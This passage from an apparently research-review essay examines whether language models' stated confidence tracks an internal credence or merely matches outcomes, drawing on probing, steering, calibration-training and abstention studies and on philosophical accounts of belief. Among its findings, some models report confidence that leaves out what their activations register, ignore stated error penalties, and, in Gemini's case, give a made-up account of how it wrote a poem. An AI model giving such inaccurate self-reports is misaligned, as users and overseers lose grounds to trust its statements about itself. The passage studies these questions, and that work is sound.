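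Perpendicular directions can still carry related quantities. In the quiz, a network might represent the topic along one direction and its state along a perpendicular one, even though topic and state are correlated. Two random directions are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests. After they removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, a new formula could still predict stated confidence 96 to 99% as well as before. The strongest correlation between the two groups of signals was 0.40 in one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most others. In this model, stated confidence varies mostly with something other than the accuracy signal, but the two are not independent.

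Miao and Ungar's prompt limits what we can conclude about confidence reports on finished answers. It asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem and told it not to solve it, so the model was rating an answer that did not yet exist. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning interfering with the rating. But their template asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal must come from the request itself.

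Miao and Ungar also steered the model's confidence reports. To build a steering vector, they asked the model the same question under 11 conditions, ranging from an instruction to assume it was probably wrong to no instruction at all. They then subtracted its average activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence. Adding or subtracting this vector moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on trivia from 48% to as high as 88% or as low as 18%.

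The vector comes from comparing activations on the same question under different instructions, so it can't simply represent topic or difficulty. It probably captures a readiness to state high or low numbers. The reports depend causally on this readiness, but it isn't obviously a credence, since a request for caution gives the model no new reason to doubt its answer.

They then combined the two signals by using the accuracy formula to estimate the model's chance of solving each math problem and steering the report towards that estimate. Calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. After this, the reports depend on the accuracy signal, but only because the experimenters connected the two. The signal may also consist largely of outside features. It comes from activations at the end of the problem, before the model has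 written anything, and Seo and colleagues' small encoder showed how much a predictor can learn from the question alone.

Other studies of models without special training also find that stated confidence leaves out internal information. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe did better than the stated confidence of reasoning models on every measure, largely because the models were overconfident. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used chains of reasoning with corrupted steps and found that the activations clearly registered the corruption, but stated confidence reflected little more than whether the output looked plausible. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) finds that the confidence models state during their reasoning rarely registers errors.

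*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of network components that inflate stated confidence. Weakening their influence improved calibration up to a point, but weakening it further made calibration worse again, which the paper attributes to the loss of useful information about confidence. The same components may therefore both inflate stated confidence and carry some of that information.

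A difference in calibration error alone is weak evidence that a model's reports leave out information in its activations. In the forecasting model from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe of the activations had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. But the two separated right from wrong forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so there is no sign that the activations contained more information about correctness on these questions than the reports did. Rescaling the overconfident reports could have removed much of the difference in calibration without using the activations.

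The same researchers found a clearer omission in one of two general-purpose GLM models. GLM-4.5-Air's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.783 for a probe on its activations. Rescaling could not produce this difference, which remained when they excluded cases in which the reasoning had already mentioned a probability. For the other model, GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar difference shrank to 0.055 after they excluded cases that gave away the answer, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

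They also had a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters answer some questions without reasoning. Its average confidence on each question hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its answers with and without reasoning. Most of the variation in its reported confidence from question to question therefore came from the prompt, not the reasoning. This could happen if the model evaluates its knowledge as soon as it reads the prompt, or if it responds to visible features of the question.

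### Commitment and correctness

If stated confidence leaves out much of the information about correctness, it may instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, as Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to submit it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know".

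Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted this choice and how well they predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

This result alone doesn't show that reports contain anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model roughly estimates its chance of being right and submits every answer whose estimate is above some cutoff. The estimate would then predict the model's choices perfectly, but it would predict correctness with some error.

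Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probability could account for and tested the remainder. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. This suggests that the remainder is neither just noise, since it predicts the choice, nor further evidence of correctness.

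In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of up to 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of a choice. A similar probe for correctness reached about 0.66. Kumaran also reports that steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed the later choices. These results fit the earlier evidence of a signal stored after the answer, but suggest that the signal mainly reflects the model's commitment to its answer.

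Ratings were still linked to choices after Kumaran controlled for the difficulty of the question. A policy based on difficulty alone could not explain this, because it would give equally difficult questions the same rating. Other visible features might still explain it, because the model sees the same question and answer when it gives the rating and when it makes the choice.

These results don't show that reports fail to track credence. Accurate credences would have predicted correctness better than these ratings did, but a model's credences can be inaccurate. For example, a model that was certain of a popular misconception would report high confidence and submit that answer. Its reports would then track its credence and its commitment, but not correctness.

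It is hard to check directly whether reports equal credence, because different measures of credence give different values. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three measures of internal confidence to the same written reasoning. On a set of expert-level questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 by a measure that uses hidden states, 0.61 by one based on token probabilities and 0.70 by agreement across samples. The researchers divided the token measure by 8 and capped it to fit a scale from 0 to 1, so its level is partly a matter of convention. Patching and steering avoid this problem because they test whether the report changes with an internal signal, which doesn't need a correct numerical scale.

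### Models trained to report confidence

Ordinary training may never reward a model for using what it represents about its own correctness. We therefore can't infer from the omissions described above what a model would learn to use under a strictly proper score.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that the original model would give to the right option. The training minimized squared error. The prediction came from a probe on the model's final activations, not from a statement in words. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with this probability. After training, the prediction's correlation with it averaged 0.73 on topics left out of training.

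The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, which they call output consistency. It is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. The two quantities differ most when a model reliably chooses the same wrong answer.

For one Qwen model tested on unfamiliar medical topics, the trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with output consistency and at 0.81 with the probability of the right option. It was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with the probability of the right option (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across the ten models, confidence generally followed consistency more closely on the medical and general science questions.

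Stated confidence also began to follow consistency earlier in training than it began to follow accuracy. The link with consistency carried over to other question sets, while the link with accuracy held only on questions close to the training data. The training probably taught the models two policies. Near the training data, a model can learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, including those on which it always chooses the same wrong option. An outside observer with records of the model's right and wrong answers could learn this too. On unfamiliar topics, those records are of little use, and the model falls back on a signal related to how settled its own answer is.

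This is some of the best evidence that training with squared error can produce confidence that follows a stand-in for the model's credence. It also shows that whether confidence does so can vary within a single test, depending on how similar the questions are to the training data. However, the evidence is correlational. The questions that models answer consistently may share features of wording that a network could learn to recognize. The training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so the network that produces the confidence is no longer the one that answers.

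In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to state in words the result of repeated sampling. Before training, the model stated nearly maximal confidence in almost every answer, and its reports had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence label by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The labels therefore depend on which answers are correct as well as on how much the samples agree, since ten identical wrong answers would get a label of 5%.

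Cacioli's preregistered experiment failed. It kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers, but this removed nearly all the low confidence labels. After training, the model stated high confidence on almost every question, and its AUROC fell to 0.509.

In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. It was 0.501 in a control run with the labels shuffled between questions, so the improvement came from the labels, not from practice with the format. Nearly every report was either 5% or 95%. The model was right on 22% of the questions where it reported 5% and 77% of those where it reported 95%, which implies a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a constant report.

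This shows that a single report can convey some of the information in ten samples, though the report may not depend on how stable the model's answer is. A model could learn from 2,000 labeled questions which kinds of trivia it tends to get wrong, much as the encoder of Seo and colleagues did from the questions alone. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Training also changed the model's answers, reducing its accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%.

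Training for calibration can also produce usable confidence reports that omit some of the information in the model's activations about which answers are right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B was trained on math with a published method that rewards calibrated confidence, then tested on competition problems outside the training set. A probe on the model's activations distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.929, while the best alternative, based on token probabilities, reached 0.865. Stated confidence did no better than that alternative. But after recalibration, stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

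None of these experiments on trained models changes the internal state while holding the text fixed. We searched the preprint literature and found no patching or steering test on a model trained with a strictly proper score, including the RLCR models of Damani and colleagues. We have causal evidence that some ordinary models' reports depend on a stored internal signal, and correlational evidence about what reports track after training. We don't have causal evidence that proper-score training makes reports depend more on the model's uncertainty.

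Damani and colleagues have released their code and models, so other researchers could run such a test. They would need pairs of questions matched for topic, difficulty and the fame of their subjects, where the model's sampled answers agree on one question and vary widely on the other. They could then copy the activations at the end of the answer to one question into the model's run on the other, and do this with the model from before RLCR training and the model from after it. If the confidence report followed the copied activations more closely after training, then training would have made the report depend more on something internal that the matched features don't capture.

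## Whether tracking a credence and matching outcomes are really distinct

An experiment that copied activations between matched questions could show that a report depends on something internal. It would not show that the something is a credence. One long-standing view of probability would settle the matter quickly. On this view, having a credence of 0.7 in an answer just means being willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is right. A model trained on the Brier score arguably makes such bets every time it states its confidence. This suggests an argument that matching outcomes and tracking a credence are the same thing:

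1. A credence is whatever state guides a system's bets.
2. A report under a strictly proper score is a bet.
3. So the state that produces a well-trained report is a credence.
4. So a report that matches outcomes well tracks a credence.

### Confidence reports as bets

The claim that a report is a bet has a precise form for the Brier score. Suppose a seller offers tickets on an answer at every price t from 0 to 1, and each ticket pays 1 if the answer is right. A model that reports R buys every ticket priced at R or less. Its total gain is

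∫₀ᴿ (Y − t) dt = RY − R²/2.

This is half of 2RY − R², the Brier-based reward that Wu and colleagues derived by averaging over users' thresholds. Once the answer is fixed, the report cannot change Y, so choosing the report with the best expected Brier score is the same as choosing which tickets to buy.

People's bets reveal their credences because people want the money and choose the bets they expect to profit from. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this works for language models. We can tell a model that we will pay it according to its Brier score, but it can't receive the payment, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

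Training adjusts the network so that high-scoring reports become more likely, whatever the model wants or expects. So even if the objection is right, training could still produce excellent reports without a promise of payment. But we would lose the usual reason for inferring a credence from a bet. Payment gives a person a reason to reveal a credence they already have, while training strengthens any process that produces the right number, including one that bases the number on the topic instead of a credence.

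### What a credence has to do

Keeling and Street distinguish two ways of understanding credences. Behaviorists hold that a credence is a number derived from an agent's choices. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, we can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of credences. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that combine with desires to cause behavior.

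The betting argument combines parts of both views, because it identifies credences by bets but treats them as states that guide the system. On a strictly behaviorist reading, a system's confidence reports on one quiz are too little evidence to identify its credences. Savage's theorem requires preferences over a wide range of acts, and a few choices can't separate what an agent believes from what it wants. Someone who refuses an even bet may doubt that they would win, or may just dislike gambling.

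Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models are literally describing the models' mental states. They reject the reading that "the model is 70% confident" is shorthand for a useful number that engineers can elicit, because researchers say they want honest models and warn that a model could be calibrated by imitation. Neither concern would make sense if researchers only wanted calibrated numbers. This is good evidence about what researchers mean, but researchers could be wrong that tracking a credence differs from matching outcomes.

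Keeling and Street's second claim is that language models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model that moves through a simulated environment by text commands and then describes its layout might have degrees of confidence about where things are. Or it might rely on statistical patterns in language that make the right description likely. Probes can predict whether statements are true, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. If a model had desires about the statements, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth, a probe could succeed without detecting any beliefs.

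Keeling and Street also claim that the usual measurements might be wrong even if credences exist. A stated confidence is one random draw from several numbers the model could have given. Agreement across samples depends on the temperature, which the user sets, so a low temperature can make an uncertain model look certain. They suggest that sampling at the training temperature without restrictions avoids this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees a link between the resulting frequencies and credences. If a model's token probabilities are 70% for "yes" and 12% for "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into a single confidence level, because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence.

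Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network for a representation that plays the role of belief. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** It should be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. For credences, the test is a strictly proper score.
- **Coherence:** It should roughly obey the laws of probability, give the same result when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences.
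- **Uniformity:** The same method of decoding it should work across subjects.
- **Use:** The model should rely on it in deciding what to write.

Their example of use is a model asked to recommend something to carry in the rain. If an experimenter changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella and perhaps suggest a newspaper.

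In earlier work, the two philosophers found that accuracy on a single dataset is not enough to show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. They tested probes that other researchers had trained to identify true statements, which were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found something else that coincided with truth in the original dataset.

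The accuracy requirement gives the betting argument some support. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to the principle of charity, under which an interpreter of an unknown language must assume that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things. If a state had no relation to the truth on any question, we would have little reason to call it a credence. So having credences at all involves matching outcomes to some extent. But the requirement covers only questions where we expect the model to be right, so a model can still have badly overconfident credences about everything else.

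### A lookup table that bets well

Suppose the quiz model takes its reports from a lookup table with the best figure for each topic, 0.75 for history and 0.45 for sport. If a credence is whatever guides a system's bets, these two entries are credences.

The table does badly on the other requirements. It gives 0.75 for the claim that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 and also for the claim that it did not, because both are about history. Someone who used these numbers as prices for $1 bets on the two claims would pay $1.50 for a pair that is certain to pay exactly $1. The table has no entry for chemistry or for the claim that two particular answers are both right. Deleting it would not change the model's answers or how the model hedges them.

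A defender of the argument could reply that 0.75 is a credence in a different proposition, that a randomly chosen history answer from this model is right. It would be a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if such an answer is right. But the user asked about the answer on Waterloo, and tracking a credence about history answers in general is different from tracking a credence about that answer.

If we define the credence as whatever produces the report, the report can't fail to track it. We then learn nothing about the model from the conclusion that good outcomes amount to tracking a credence. The definition also leaves out the internal figure's effect on other behavior. In the strong state, the overconfident quiz model has an internal figure of 0.99 but reports 0.90 to get the best score. Suppose it also looks an answer up only if the internal figure is below 0.95. It would then answer its strong-state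 questions without checking, which fits a credence of 0.99 but not 0.90. Its bets on the two tasks imply different credences, and the betting view gives no reason to prefer the one implied by the scored report.

### Whether confidence guides other decisions

Whether real models resemble the lookup table depends partly on what else their confidence affects. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects the decision to abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

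GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The best predictor of abstention by far was the probability it had given its chosen option in the first round, rescaled to fit its accuracy. The standardized effect of this confidence was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. This is evidence that GPT-4o did not decide whether to abstain from those features alone. But it did not use its confidence very efficiently. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its rescaled confidence had a reported AUROC of 0.90, so a strict cutoff on it would have raised accuracy much further.

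The researchers then steered Gemma's activations. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answer options, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

This is strong evidence that the steered direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. To build the steering vector, the researchers compared cases where the best real option was far more probable than abstention with cases where it was only slightly more probable. Gemma always gives its most probable response, so it abstains exactly when abstention becomes more probable than the best real option. The "shift of confidence" in their analysis is a change in the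 gap between these same two probabilities. The vector might therefore represent a readiness to abstain.

Their results on stated confidence avoid this problem, because each model rated its first-round answer in a separate step that didn't mention abstaining. The ratings predicted later abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for difficulty and the rescaled probabilities. The probabilities also predicted abstention after the researchers accounted for the ratings. The ratings and probabilities correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4.

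In Gemma, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, 27 percentage points more than rescaled probability did. They explained 58% of the variation in rescaled probability, 45 points more than stated confidence did. Adding either measure to the activations improved the prediction of the other by less than 0.3 points. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readings of a richer internal state. The result for probability is less surprising than the result for stated confidence, because the network computes its answer probabilities directly from the activations at that position.

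Two partly independent measures both predict the same decision here, whereas the betting argument assumes that one state guides the system's bets. Although the activations are the richer state, they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the rescaled probability. Information that helps explain how a model bets may therefore not help predict whether it is right.

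In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was very cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. We couldn't tell from its choices alone whether GPT-4o had a credence of 0.46, or a credence of 0.80 and a strong aversion to errors.

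A model's choices may still be a better guide to its uncertainty than its reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which models either answer a question or delegate it. The game is designed to discourage models from using surface signs of difficulty to guess how certain they should be. The entropy of a model's answers measures how widely it spreads its probability over the options. In most cases, the models' decisions were more closely related to this entropy than their stated confidence was. The decisions were also less closely related to the surface signs than stated confidence was. If bets reveal credences, the decision to delegate seems to be a more revealing bet than stated confidence.

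### Models that ignore the stakes

A credence should affect a decision differently when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework they call RiskEval. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. The prompt states the penalty, which ranges up to 100. A model with confidence c expects to earn c − (1 − c)λ by answering, so it should answer only if

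c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The required confidence is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 0.51. Across penalties of 10 or more, its decisions agreed with the rule above only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

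Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to submit. At high penalties, this improved all ten models' results on the exam by 0.31 to 0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They interpret the gains as evidence that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it.

The gains are weak evidence for that. Every model's score was still negative after the correction, and a model that always abstained would have scored 0. The improvement could have come entirely from answering fewer questions, even if stated confidence didn't identify which answers to keep. Stated confidence was also very inaccurate on this exam, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. The experiment does show that these models' decisions don't fit their stated confidence, which is a problem for the view that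 both are bets guided by one state.

On a strict betting view, a model that answers everything at a penalty of 100 has a credence of at least 0.99 in every answer. It seems more likely that the penalty doesn't influence the model much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal confidence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

The two studies may not conflict. In the abstention study, the prompt either urged caution or gave a confidence threshold, while in RiskEval the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty. A model could use its confidence and still get the threshold wrong. Abstention also depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis, and Gemma largely ignored the threshold instruction until they rephrased it. The evidence supports the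 claim that confidence guides some decisions in some models under suitable prompts. That is a larger role than confidence has in the lookup table, but a much smaller one than we expect a person's credences to have.

### Privileged access

Another proposal is that a report tracks an internal state only if the model has better access to that state than an outsider does. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan defend a weaker standard, which requires only that the report is accurate and that the state causes it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, and they concluded that it was imitating human accounts of writing. But when Gemini inferred from its own text that its temperature was low, they accepted this as a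 minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had shaped the text.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have learned the same thing from the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

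In their temperature experiment, the models did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on other models' text. These reports fail the weaker standard too, since it requires accuracy. By contrast, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents causal evidence that some self-reports about other internal states depend on those states, though it is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary use.

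The limit on computation is essential for language models. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it and examine every activation, so without the limit no model would have privileged access to anything. Under the limit, we compare a short confidence report only with what an outsider can learn using as little computation.

In the original quiz, an outsider who guesses "strong" for every history question and "weak" for every sport question is right 75% of the time. A report based on the model's state identifies that state every time, so the model has privileged access. If the topic fixes the state, the outsider is always right too, and the model no longer has privileged access even if its report still depends causally on the state. Privileged access is therefore too strict a test of whether a report tracks a credence.

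Privileged access is also different from the information gap. A model could have privileged access to a credence that is unrelated to whether its answers are right, and the gap would then be zero.

The dispute resembles an older one about people. Comsa and Shanahan contrast the traditional view, that a mind is directly present to itself, with the view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. A feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer, might likewise come from direct access to memory or from an inference based on cues such as how readily an answer comes to mind.

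*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a Qwen model to produce a score for whether it knows an answer, then selected 1,149 trivia questions on which all 16 of its sampled answers were wrong. The average score was 0.413 where the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer and 0.808 where it nearly always did. However, the second group had only 31 questions, and the correlation across all the questions was weak, at 0.24. The paper also didn't compare the trained model with the model before training, so the training may not have caused the pattern.

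A score based on direct access to whether the model knew the answer should have been low throughout, so the result fits inference from cues. But it also fits the model having direct access to its credence. If the model had a high credence in the wrong answers it kept repeating, a score of 0.808 could be a faithful report of that mistaken credence.

### Three positions and three test cases

On one view, tracking a credence and matching outcomes are sharply distinct. Credences, on this view, are real states, and whether a report depends on one is separate from whether the report is accurate. The main support for this view is that the two can vary independently, as they do when a model faithfully reports a mistaken credence.

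Another view is that the difference is a matter of degree. This follows naturally from Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, since a state can be more or less coherent and guide more or fewer decisions. A state that produces good bets on one quiz would then be slightly like a credence, and it would be much more like one if it produced good bets everywhere.

An intermediate position is that tracking a credence and matching outcomes are clearly distinct only after we name an internal variable and a range of cases. "Does the report track the model's credence?" then becomes, for example, "Among equally difficult history questions, does changing this variable change the report?"

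All three positions imply something plausible about the lookup table. If the distinction is sharp, the table matches outcomes as well as the topic allows and tracks no credence. If it is a matter of degree, the table has almost none of the features of a credence. If we have to name the variable that reports depend on, we can say that the table's reports depend on the topic but not on the strong or weak state.

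If we kept improving the table by adding entries for every subject, making them obey the laws of probability and letting the model consult them whenever it decides what to check, it would eventually be reasonable to call the entries credences. There would be no exact point at which they became credences. This favors the view that having a credence is a matter of degree, although someone who draws a sharp line between credences and table entries can reply that the distinction may be real even if its boundary is vague.

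Tracking a credence is harder to distinguish from matching outcomes when the topic fixes the model's credence. If a model reports 0.9 on every history question and 0.3 on every sport question, it could be reading either its credence or the topic. Someone who holds that these are distinct can propose an intervention that changes the credence but not the network's representation of the topic. This works if the network represents the two separately. If one signal serves as both, no such intervention exists, and it isn't clear what the difference would consist in.

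Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree would look at what else the signal does. It resembles a credence if it also controls hedging and abstaining, and a representation of the topic if it mainly controls vocabulary. On the intermediate position, the answer depends on which cases are included, because the two policies give the same reports on every quiz question but different reports on history questions obscure enough to put the model in the weak state.

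The remaining case is a model that learns its own error rates from experience. Suppose the original quiz model gets feedback on each answer, gets 30 of its first 40 history questions right, and reports 0.75 on the next one. The lookup table gives the same number, but this model's number would change if its accuracy changed, and the model could use it to decide which answers to check.

Such a case may be more hypothetical than it sounds. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research that found that language models struggle to adjust their confidence based on past performance. The same research did not find this limitation in people.

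If a model learned this way, its report would depend only on the topic and its record. Yet we could naturally say that the model had good evidence for a credence of 0.75 and reported that credence. A feature-based policy can therefore track a credence, even though it falls short of the best score by the whole information gap.

This is awkward for the sharp line, because the model now has two candidates for its credence. A person can be in the same position if they feel certain of every date they recall but know that a quarter of those dates are wrong. Either their feeling of certainty or their considered estimate of 75% could reasonably be called their credence, and they may act on the first when they speak and on the second when they decide whether to check. If having a credence is a matter of degree, both can partly qualify, but we still don't know which one a report follows. On the intermediate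 position, we can find out by changing the record while holding the state fixed, or the reverse, and seeing whether the report changes.

The intermediate position is therefore the most useful for designing experiments. But it gives no reason to call the named variable a credence, so we still need requirements like Herrmann and Levinstein's to justify that label. These requirements are compatible with the intermediate position, because a report can definitely depend on a particular signal even if it is a matter of degree whether that signal is a credence.
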